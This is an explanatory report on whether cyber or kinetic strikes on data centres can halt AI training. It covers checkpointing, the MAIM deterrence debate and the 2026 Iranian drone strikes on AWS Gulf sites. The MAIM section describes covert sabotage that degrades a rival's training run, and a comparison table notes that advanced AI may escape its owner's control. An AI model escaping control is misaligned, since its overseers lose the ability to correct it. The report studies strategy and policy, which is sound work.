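# Can cyber and kinetic strikes reliably stop AI training?

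## What AI training depends on and what it would mean to stop it

A large AI model is produced by a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips compute for weeks or months to set the numbers that make up the model. These chips are housed in data centres, so a state that feared a rival's progress in AI might attack those buildings. It could use a kinetic strike, which does physical damage with drones, missiles or bombs, or cyber sabotage, which disrupts or degrades a system through its software or control equipment. One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would have states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening such sabotage. Data centres have also become targets in ordinary wars. Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes how Iranian drones hit Amazon sites in the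 Gulf in March 2026 and Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex in October.

Critics doubt that damaging a data centre would end training. The rival may have copies of the unfinished model, own other sites, or rebuild. An attack's effect depends on which parts of the process it removes and which survive elsewhere.

### The parts of a training run

Before training, a language model is a large set of arbitrary numbers, called parameters. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, predict every next token (a word or piece of a word), measure the error, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one training run in unusual detail. The team's largest model has about 375 billion parameters. Its main training stage took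 450,000 steps of about 34 million tokens each, or 15.1 trillion tokens in all. The finished parameters, called the model weights, take up 758 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary solid-state drive.

The chips the team used each have 141 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model. Developers therefore spread the model and its data over a cluster, a group of chips linked closely enough to train one model together. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the infrastructure company Lablup, describes a fairly small cluster of 504 chips in 63 servers, with very fast links among the eight chips in each server and a dedicated network between the servers. At every step, the chips must combine their proposed adjustments over that network before continuing, so a single slow server delays all the others.

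A cluster also needs a lot of electricity, and cooling to remove the heat. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts computing equipment at about 80 per cent of the capital cost of a current data centre, citing Bank of America. The building, electrical systems and cooling make up the rest. Large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive in North America, so the price of equipment is a poor guide to how long its loss would last.

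Data and staff are the remaining inputs. The K2-Horizon training data is 21.6 terabytes, which a developer can copy to another site much as it copies the weights. Staff are harder to duplicate. Before the main run begins, they use small experiments to choose the mix of data and the size of the adjustments, and they intervene when the run goes wrong. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that computing capacity, or compute, is faster to amass than AI's other inputs, because advantages in talent and data take years to build.

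### Checkpoints

Long computations fail often, so developers save their progress. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run's state, from which the run can resume. It holds the weights and usually the optimiser state, a record of recent adjustments that guides the next ones. *K2-Horizon* describes a run that saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, with a scheduled job that copied completed checkpoints out of the cluster to Amazon's cloud storage. The developers went back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times in the main stage, mostly after the model's error suddenly jumped. The deepest of these rollbacks discarded 4,217 steps, just under one per cent of the stage. An incomplete copy can also be enough to continue training, since nearly halfway through the developers deliberately discarded the optimiser state and continued from the weights alone, on a new mix of data, with a warm-up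 of 1,000 steps.

Interruptions are even more common in the largest clusters. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) at Meta report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a run on about 100,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes. In the usual design, every chip must then restart from the last checkpoint, which can take ten minutes and leave only 44 per cent of the time for useful work. They changed the design so that only the group of chips containing the fault restarts while the rest continue. This cut the delay to three minutes and raised the share of useful time to 80 per cent.

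An attacker who only crashes a training run is therefore causing a problem that engineers already handle many times a day. But everyday faults affect one chip or one server, and operators keep spares nearby. An attack could disable a whole site, including the spares, and the developer would then depend on whatever it has stored or built elsewhere.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and everyday use

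The stage described so far is pretraining, in which the model acquires most of its knowledge by predicting text. It took most of the compute for K2-Horizon and has the strictest limits on how far apart the chips can be. Salpekar and colleagues measured that in Meta's network, messages between chips in different buildings take 30 times as long as messages within one rack. The engineers therefore keep each full copy of the model inside one building, spread over thousands of chips, and send only the pooled adjustments between buildings. A run of 100,000 chips already has to span several buildings, but those buildings are close together. Newer methods of training one model across distant sites loosen this constraint.

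In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and a group of training chips adjusts the weights to favour the answers that scored well. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system in use at the Chinese company ByteDance, notes that producing the answers can take more than 90 per cent of the time. Chips in a different data centre can do that part, provided that the new weights, sometimes several terabytes, reach them after each update. The scoring can also be done elsewhere, as in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), where the run used a separate cluster for it. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a live test over the public internet cut the volume of each weight update more than a hundredfold without harming training.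 Only the chips that adjust the weights still have to be close together, and they can be a minority of the chips used.

Everyday use of a finished model, which engineers call inference, requires the least physical closeness between chips. One copy of the largest K2-Horizon model is meant to run on a single server with several chips. Copies can serve different users without exchanging data, so the developer can run them in as many places as it likes. A strike that halted the next model's pretraining would therefore leave the current model in service wherever a copy and a few working servers remained.

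### The size of the largest sites

Pretraining's appetite for closely linked chips has produced very large sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from a research group that tracks construction through satellite images and permits, put the three biggest in early November 2026 at these capacities:

| Site | Power available to computing equipment |
|---|---|
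| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | about 1,037 megawatts |
| Colossus 2, Memphis area | about 946 megawatts |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | about 824 megawatts |

A site planned in Wisconsin would reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch AI expects four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

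Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts that site's computing power at the equivalent of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of measure. The largest site had the equivalent of about 100,000 in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* expects these "megacampuses" to become high-value targets. But a large site doesn't necessarily host a single large training run. Four companies use Colossus 2, and a campus may handle many jobs at once, so destroying one may disrupt part of several programmes without stopping any of them completely.

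### Four kinds of loss

An attack on AI training may interrupt a run, destroy a building, destroy chips, or remove the weights and know-how. These losses differ greatly in severity, but people who speak of "stopping" AI training tend to treat them as one.

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A developer plans a run of 90 days. The attack comes at the end of day 60, and a checkpoint from the end of day 59 is safe in another city. Before the attack 30 days of work remained; now 31 do, because day 60 has to be repeated. If the developer must wait *W* days for working equipment, and the new equipment runs at *s* times the speed of the old, then

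delay = *W* + 31/*s* − 30 days.

On equipment of the same speed, this comes to *W* + 1 days. The checkpoint limits the lost computation to one day, and the rest of the delay is waiting. The table below uses made-up but not absurd values of *W*.

| What the attack removes | Wait before training resumes | Run finishes on | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day's progress | 2 days of repairs | day 93 | 3 days |
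| The building, with the chips intact | 365 days for a new one | day 456 | 366 days |
| The chips, with the building intact | 180 days for replacements | day 271 | 181 days |
| Every copy of the weights, with the cluster intact | 2 days of checks | day 152 | 62 days |

In the last row, the developer starts again from zero and repeats all 60 days. That is painful, but the time lost can't exceed the time already spent on the run, whereas losing equipment can delay training for longer than that.

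The two middle rows also depend most on their assumptions, because they apply only if the developer has no other cluster to train on. If it has a second cluster of equal size, busy with other work, and needs 14 days to clear that work and move the run, both delays fall to 15 days. If the second cluster is half as fast, the delay is 46 days. The computing capacity that the developer owns elsewhere and is willing to divert from other uses can matter more than anything the attacker does to the first site. This holds only if the other chips are linked closely enough for training, and chips bought to serve customers from many small sites may not be.

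Which of the two middle losses causes the longer delay depends on who suffers it. If an attack destroys both the chips and the hall, the waits largely overlap, so the longer one determines the delay. A company with good access to suppliers may find that chips arrive before a new hall is ready for them. A country cut off from suppliers can wait longer for the chips than for the hall. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that Yandex's supercomputers ran on American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace. For such a country, the 180 days in the table could be far too short.

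Weights are the easiest of the four to protect against a strike, because copying them takes little effort. Copies protect other data in the same way. After its losses in the Gulf, Amazon could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the damaged sites, but most customers recovered from copies elsewhere. A copy also has to be free of errors. Salpekar and colleagues describe accidental errors that corrupted a model's numbers without stopping the run, and some took days to trace. If such an error had entered the invented run on day 40 and nobody noticed until day 60, the checkpoint from day 59 would contain it too. The developer would have to return to day 40, and the delay would be *W* + 20 days instead of *W* + 1.

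Know-how does not fit in the table. It consists of code, records of past experiments and the judgement of the people who ran them. Destroying a data centre removes little of it, but a developer that lost it would have to repeat the research that came before the training run, which could take much longer than 90 days.

### Three aims, and what "reliably" means for each

An attacker might want to end one training run, delay a rival's programme by a stated amount of time, or keep the rival from reaching its goal for as long as the attacker wishes. Analysts often call the second aim delay and the third denial. The same attack can achieve one aim and fail at another, so the test of whether strikes are reliable depends on the aim.

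An attack on a single run is reliable if, in nearly every case, that run never produces a finished model. The first three attacks in the table above only postpone the run, and even the fourth leaves the developer free to start an identical one two days later. A run ends permanently when the developer can no longer resume it or no longer thinks it worth resuming, perhaps because better chips and methods have become available in the meantime.

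Any claim that an attack would delay a rival needs to specify a minimum delay and its probability, such as at least twelve months in nine cases out of ten, after the rival has done its best to recover. An average is not enough, because an attack that delays the rival by two years half the time and two weeks the other half has an average effect of about a year, but the attacker could not plan around it. The delay required also depends on the attacker's purpose. If the record for the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, the leaders' largest site will grow by a factor of about 3.3 while a stalled programme stands still for a year. A year's delay might be plenty for an attacker trying to stay ahead, but far too little for one hoping to negotiate a treaty in the meantime.

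Denial is the hardest to achieve, because the attacker has to succeed every time the rival rebuilds. If each attack has a 90 per cent chance of working and the attacks are independent, the chance that ten in a row all work is about 35 per cent (0.9^10). Real attacks would not be independent. An attacker that controls the rival's airspace may find later attacks easier, and a rival that has learned to hide its sites will make them harder. In either case, the attacker must keep finding the sites and stay willing to strike them for years.

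A rival can defend against these attacks in three broad ways. Rebuilding, or reconstitution, restores lost capacity through repair, new construction, or chips taken from other work. Dispersal spreads capacity over many sites, and decentralised training also spreads a single run over them, so losing one site removes only a fraction of the capacity. Protection uses burial, reinforced construction, air defence, or spare power and cooling to make each site harder to damage.

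## The proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage, and the doubts about it

A state that can damage a rival's AI programme might never need to, if the rival holds back for fear of attack. Deterrence means discouraging an action by making it look likely to fail or to do more harm than good to whoever takes it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) applied this idea to AI under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which echoes the nuclear doctrine of Mutual Assured Destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

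### How the threat would work

The argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might develop weapons its rivals could not defend against. If that state lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. So they would have reason to disable the project before it was finished, and a government that foresaw this might decide not to start. Hendrycks and colleagues offer MAIM partly as a forecast of what states will do anyway and partly as advice on how to make the resulting standoff safer.

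The forecast depends on sabotage being fairly easy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point to several weaknesses in AI projects. Leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable foreign intelligence service to get in. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. A developer could fix these problems, but only with time and money that its competitors would be spending on AI.

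An attacker would begin with the mildest measures and escalate if they failed. This escalation ladder starts with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run so that the model turns out worse than expected. Overt cyberattacks come next, then kinetic strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder methods are enough. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to build data centres in remote places, so that a strike would kill fewer civilians and be less likely to start a larger war.

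Because checkpoints limit how much work is lost when a training run is spoiled, an attacker who wants a long delay usually has to disable equipment. The surest way to do that is near the top of the escalation ladder, where the risk of war is greatest.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Under Mutual Assured Destruction, each side can still devastate the other after absorbing a nuclear attack, so neither gains by attacking first. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy identify seven features that make this standoff stable. They find that sabotage of AI lacks four of these features and that the other three are doubtful.

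| Under nuclear deterrence | Under MAIM, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is a clear trigger for retaliation | AI advances gradually, with no obvious point at which to respond |
| States can see an attack coming | A rival may hide its project, or outsiders may misjudge the AI's abilities |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI-enabled attacks may be hard to trace |
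| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether they would survive an attack by advanced AI |
| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | An attack on an AI project may fail |
| Weapons do not launch themselves | Advanced AI may escape its owner's control |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Governments have not adopted MAIM's rules |

The fifth row bears most directly on whether strikes can stop training. A nuclear power can be confident that enough of its missiles would get through to do terrible damage. Wildeford and Delaney see no such assurance for attacks on AI. A cyberattack may leave much of a project intact. After a kinetic strike, the developer can rebuild or move the training run to another site. It can also prepare by spreading training over many places or putting the chips underground, though these two preparations were partly predictions when they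 wrote in 2025.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison uses the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it becomes dangerous. They liken MAIM to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. Their reply answers the points in the third and fourth rows well, because sabotage can stop a project even if nobody learns who did it, and a state that acts early does not first have to survive an attack by a rival's superintelligence.

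But the reply makes the fifth row more important, because if the threat consists of disabling the project, doubt about whether an attack would work applies to the whole threat. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, concedes that uncertainty about whether sabotage would work makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. They think the problem is small while security is terrible and there are few leading data centres, but expect that states will eventually have to deal with it.

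Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, has a deeper objection to the analogy. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that the Cold War was stable because the victim of a first strike could always strike back, which made striking first futile. Under MAIM, by contrast, states would have to keep a first strike ready and make sure it would work.

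### How certain a threat has to be

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) applies the distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment to the proposal. In deterrence by denial, the threat is that the forbidden action will fail, in this case because the AI project is sabotaged. In deterrence by punishment, the threat is of further harm, such as retaliatory attacks on the rival's other assets, that would leave the rival worse off even if the action succeeded.

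A simple calculation shows how much certainty denial requires. Suppose a project costs *C* and is worth *G* to the state if it succeeds. Rivals try to sabotage it with probability *q*, and an attempt ends the project for good with probability *p*. The state comes out ahead on average if (1 − *pq*)*G* is more than *C*. The threat therefore deters a state that cares only about averages when

*pq* > 1 − *C*/*G*.

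If success is worth twice the cost, a project breaks even when the combined chance that rivals attack and that the attack works is 50 per cent. If success is worth ten times the cost, that chance has to exceed 90 per cent to deter the project, and at a hundred times, 99 per cent. An 80 per cent chance that rivals attack and an 80 per cent chance that the attack works give a combined chance of only 64 per cent, which falls short of the two higher thresholds.

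Deterrence by denial doesn't always require near certainty that an attack will succeed, but it requires more certainty as the prize grows, and MAIM assumes a world-changing prize. This reasoning also assumes that a successful attack ends the project. If an attack only delays the project, much of the prize remains unless someone else wins it first. MIRI concludes that sabotage would probably delay superintelligence without preventing it, and that the threat of delay is too weak to deter a state that believes its survival is at stake.

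Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, in RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), question whether the threat of losing a project can deter anyone. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they observe that a state loses about as much by stopping its own programme as by having a rival wreck it. Either way it ends up without the programme, but if it goes ahead it has a chance of success. The added cost of going ahead is the money spent before the attack, which is *C* in the calculation above.

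The result changes if the rivals' response also punishes the state by doing harm *H*, whether or not it ends the project. The state is then deterred when *pqG* + *qH* is greater than *G* − *C*. Suppose a project costs 1 and is worth 10, and *p* and *q* are both 50 per cent. Denial alone reduces the expected gain by only 2.5, when deterrence requires a reduction of more than 9. The harm would have to exceed 13 to deter the state. A nuclear war could easily do harm on that scale, which is why even a modest chance of one can make governments cautious.

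To show that uncertain threats can work, Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, note that American generals have suggested a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No rival seems eager to test that threshold. But rivals in that case doubt only whether the response would come, not whether it would hurt them. With MAIM, the target may also doubt that the attack would achieve much, and keeping the trigger vague does not remove that doubt.

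The calculation leaves out two considerations that have opposite effects. MIRI points out that governments are often averse to risk, and may refuse a gamble that looks good on average if they could lose an enormous investment. But the calculation also assumes that a government loses nothing by abandoning the race. A government that expects a rival to finish first may think stopping is the greater gamble.

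Hendrycks and Khoja also dispute that MAIM has to prevent superintelligence to be useful. They argue that a state that insists on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its projects, leaving less for research. Its rivals could push it towards safer methods by threatening sabotage mainly against the riskiest ones. If it fortified its sites and refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. Sabotage could have all these effects even if its results were uncertain. However, these arguments support using sabotage to slow and steer a rival, and don't strengthen the case that it can prevent the rival from building superintelligence.

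### Whether the attacker would go through with it

Uncertainty also affects the state making the threat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, calculates how large a prize would have to be to justify a nuclear first strike:

*V\** = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

Here *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, *D* is the loss from the nuclear war that follows a failure, and *I* is the initial outlay. With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is justified if the prize is worth at least about 12. The prize has to be worth 102 if the chance is 50 per cent, and 910 if it is 10 per cent.

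A strike on a data centre is in one way less attractive than this formula implies. It leaves the victim's missiles untouched, so the attacker might face retaliation even if the strike succeeds completely, whereas a successful nuclear first strike would remove the victim's ability to retaliate. However, *Strategic Preemption* argues that waiting is also dangerous in an AI race. If the leader gains total dominance, the loser will be unable to strike back, so a state may attack while it still has a chance of success, even a poor one.

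In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller notes that some attacks on AI would have very little downside for the attacker. A state might try those even with a minuscule chance of success. Threats of low-level sabotage are therefore credible, but the sabotage would be only a nuisance to the target. A missile strike could do far more damage, but the target has more reason to doubt that the attacker would launch one.

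How much either side would risk depends on how decisive superintelligence would be, which is also disputed. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same volume, doubts that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, would let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear opponent. The opponent could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off outside networks, and the attacker could never test its plan in the real world. If Fearon is right, *G* is smaller than MAIM assumes, so racers are easier to deter, but their rivals also have less reason to risk a war by attacking them. Mueller adds that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, so a mistaken fear of defeat could be enough to prompt an attack.

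### Red lines and what rivals can see

A state that makes a deterrent threat also has to specify what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, in most projections, this process would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

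MIRI doubts that this would be early enough. A recursion might move faster than expected, and by then rivals would have almost no margin for error. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. An earlier limit on a model's abilities would also be hard to apply, because developers can't reliably predict what the next model will be able to do, and they often extend its abilities after the main training run. A foreign government would have to judge those abilities from a distance.

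A rival state's spies might well find the buildings that house AI chips, but they would have more trouble learning what the chips were doing. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), a political scientist, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals could easily mistake a national cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence. He also worries that they could overlook a real advance. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American policymakers in January 2025 because the Chinese company had needed much less money and infrastructure than American developers of comparable models. A rival counting chips would have missed the improvement in methods.

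False alarms could lead a government to attack more harmless projects than dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of 100 large computing projects are real bids for superintelligence, and that an intelligence service correctly flags 90 per cent of those but also flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. On average it will flag 4.5 dangerous projects and 9.5 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be wrong. Even a government that acted on every warning would still miss one real bid in ten.

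More inspection would help, but it is hard to get. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state must be able to detect violations before it can credibly threaten to respond to them. Arnold adds that spying to monitor a rival is hard to separate from spying to steal its technology, so the rival has a strong reason to resist.

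Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can begin with vague limits and clarify them through talks. If talks fail, a state can use a minor act of sabotage to signal that its rival has gone too far. That may work if the rival understands the signal and has time to respond. Covert sabotage would work less well as a signal, because the victim may mistake it for an ordinary technical fault.

MIRI would set the red line earlier, at things outsiders can observe, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could see a violation sooner and would have longer to act. But this limit would restrict harmless uses of advanced AI along with dangerous ones, so governments would have to give up much more to comply.

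### The danger of a wider war

The RAND critics think an effective strike campaign would be almost impossible to keep limited. According to Mazarr's summary of their paper, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hundreds of targets is the scale of a campaign to deny a rival AI altogether. Interrupting one training run at one very large site would take far fewer strikes but achieve correspondingly less.

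Even a limited attack could spread. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Conventional missiles carry a different risk. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that China apparently can't launch its long-range missiles in a way that would let Americans know the warheads were not nuclear. ("ASI" is short for artificial superintelligence.)

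Better computer security could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, says that security therefore has to be strong enough to keep the technology from criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects. It is hard to see how a company could aim for that level or know it had reached it.

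The RAND researchers fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both sides watch each other anxiously and are ready to strike on ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps and better communication would reduce them. They are right that the fear would exist anyway. Whether a declared policy of sabotage reduces or increases it depends largely on whether the two sides reach these agreements before the first crisis.

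Wildeford and Delaney also wrote in 2025 that people regarded missile strikes on data centres as far outside normal behaviour. That is less true now. The Council on Foreign Relations article on the Yandex attacks describes them as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own data centres. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, and bombing a data centre in peacetime to stop AI research would be a much larger step.

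Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, discusses strikes on Chinese data centres in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). According to the French technology site Developpez.com, which quotes the report, he urges Washington to plan for extreme measures, including conventional bombing and preventive cyberattacks. He also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. His recommendation to plan for strikes is not much evidence that they would work.

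### Delaney's estimate

Delaney later tried to estimate how likely the whole argument is to be true. He considers the case in which America leads in AI and China tries to stop it. He divides MAIM into three claims and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier claims are true.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence | about 70% | 70% |
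| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% | 42% |
| America backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | about 25% |

On the first claim, Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely and to grow more aware of what AI can do. He is not fully convinced, because Chinese leaders may not believe speculative accounts of total dominance, and even superintelligence might not overcome nuclear weapons. On the second, he thinks the strategic reasons for attacking are strong, but that a government would find it psychologically and institutionally hard to start. China might also prefer to copy American advances and stay close behind. On the third, he expects America to want to avoid a major war, though its leaders may think China is bluffing or be unwilling to look weak.

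The one-in-four result depends partly on how America reacts politically, which is the third claim, so it is not simply the chance that strikes work. Before that reaction is counted, Delaney's numbers give a 42 per cent chance of attacks that cause at least six months' delay. The second claim, put at 60 per cent, covers both whether China attacks and whether the attacks cause a six-month delay, so we can't tell how much of the doubt belongs to each.

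Delaney's figure also leaves out the possibility that America slows down because it expects an attack, and China therefore never attacks. MAIM would then have worked as intended, but Delaney's second claim, read literally, would be false. He does recognise that America might choose not to race, at least not visibly, if it thought China would attack and win the confrontation.

The numbers are one analyst's judgements, and small changes to them matter. Raising each by ten percentage points gives about 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 per cent. The six-month threshold is also modest. At the recent pace of construction, the computing power of the largest AI site grows by a factor of about 1.8 in that time. Six months could decide a close race, but it is far too short to keep superintelligence out of a rival's hands. Delaney treats whether the standoff could last for years or decades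 as a further question, and thinks the answer depends on whether each side can verify what the other is doing.

### Agreeing to stay vulnerable

MAIM's defenders also argue that states could choose to keep strikes reliable. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that governments which value the standoff might agree to keep their compute centralised, leave it unprotected in certain ways, and tell each other how much they have and how they are using it. One state could impose part of this alone by threatening to sabotage any large underground data centre a rival began to build. Delaney lists similar measures for those who favour MAIM, including using remote sites and choosing not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity.

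Other RAND researchers recommend nearly the reverse. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the US AI industry more resilient so that rivals see less point in attacking it. Mazarr favours hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, and wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI progress. He believes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so neither country is likely to face a single moment when it must strike or submit. If he is wrong, resilience could protect the project that a rival fears most.

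An agreement to stay vulnerable would also expose data centres to attackers who had not signed it, and would make a country's ordinary online services easier to disrupt in a war. The state most determined to build superintelligence would gain the most from cheating. It might secretly spread its chips over many small sites while its rivals left theirs in the open. Large underground sites would be harder to conceal, because digging them takes years and rivals could respond before the chips were installed.

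## Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf, 2026

The debate over MAIM began before anyone had seen what an air strike does to a large commercial data centre. The first evidence came in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. American and Israeli forces had started bombing Iran at the end of February, and Iran was retaliating against neighbouring states that host American bases. In *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), Fortune's AI editor writes that these were probably the first air strikes aimed deliberately at data centres.

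### How the damage spread

AWS groups its data centres into regions, including one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Each region has several availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power supply, so a fire or power cut in one zone should leave the others running.

The AWS (2026) customer status log records the order of events. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, objects struck a data centre in the Emirates and started a fire. About 17 hours later, a second zone in the Emirates and one in Bahrain lost power within minutes of each other. AWS at first described the failures as local power problems. The technology news site The Stack noted that the company took nearly 36 hours to confirm that drones were responsible. Drones had hit two sites in the Emirates directly, and a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged it.

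The drone impacts caused only part of the harm. At the first site, the fire department cut off both the outside supply and the generators while it fought the fire, so servers that the drone hadn't hit shut down too. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. Water from the firefighting also caused damage at some sites. Before anything could restart, engineers had to repair the buildings and their power and cooling systems, and make sure that staff could work there safely. AWS gave no count of lost servers in its public notices, so it's hard to tell whether the buildings or the machines will take longer to replace.

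The failure also spread through software. AWS designed its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone, and it kept working normally after the first strike. After the second Emirates zone failed, many attempts to save or retrieve data failed too. Customers could no longer start new servers anywhere in the region, even in the zone that no drone had hit.

In Bahrain, the loss of a single zone caused similar trouble at first. According to *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (Kong, 2026), the software company's engineers tried to move its services to the other Bahrain zones, but essential AWS services there weren't responding. They set up a temporary copy that let customers' systems connect and read their settings but not change them. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) attributes the wider disruption to physical damage to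 several sites at once, which standard cloud backup arrangements could not handle. Kahn reports that the outages affected banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the Gulf.

### From hours to months

AWS's forecasts of the repair time grew as its engineers learned more and the war went on.

| Date of notice | Emirates | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours | Not yet damaged |
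| 2 March | At least a day | At least a day |
| 30 April | Several months | Several months |
| 15 September | Data held only in one zone is lost; AWS is replacing equipment but gives no completion date | Data held only in this region is lost; next update due in early 2027 |

Software changes restored some functions long before the buildings were ready. By 3 March, customers in the Emirates could again save and retrieve new files, but full access to older files depended on repairing the damaged sites.

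Recovery took longer than forecast. In early May, Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could take nearly half a year. By mid-September, more than six months after the first strike, neither the Emirates region nor the Bahrain region was back to normal. AWS by then counted all three Emirates zones as affected, including the one that was unaffected in March. The outage was worse in Bahrain, where a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline.

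AWS said in its notices that it had given up on recovering certain data, but that it was replacing equipment in the Emirates and still working on the other two zones there. It promised long-term support to customers in Bahrain but did not commit to a reopening date. Some headlines, such as Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026), went further and implied that AWS had given up on the sites.

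The public log had no newer entry on either region by 12 November, 256 days after the first strike. Sentivel's outage page, *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, still listed both regions as down after that date.

These forecasts suggest that an attacker would struggle to predict how long a strike would delay its target. AWS had engineers on site and full knowledge of its own equipment, yet in the first days it could not tell how long repairs would take. An attacker relying on satellite images would know less. Iran's strikes caused a closure of more than eight months, but Iran could hardly have counted on that in advance, and one campaign is too little evidence to estimate how likely another would be to cause a similar delay.

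### How customers moved elsewhere

After the sites closed, most of the work that customers had been doing there continued elsewhere. A cloud customer rents servers and usually doesn't care which ones. To move, it needs a copy of its data, its programs and their settings outside the damaged region. It then rents servers in a new region, loads the copy onto them, and redirects its users' traffic there. On 2 March AWS advised customers to move, preferably to Europe. It later also suggested regions in the United States and Asia, depending on how much delay a customer could tolerate and any rules about where its data had to be stored.

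How well a customer recovered from the strikes depended largely on where it kept copies of its data. The table shows what happened to data that customers had not moved out by the time the Bahrain region failed in April.

| Where the customer kept the data | Emirates | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the zone hit first | Lost | Lost |
| In other zones of the same region | AWS still working on recovery in September | Lost |
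| Also in another region | Safe | Safe |

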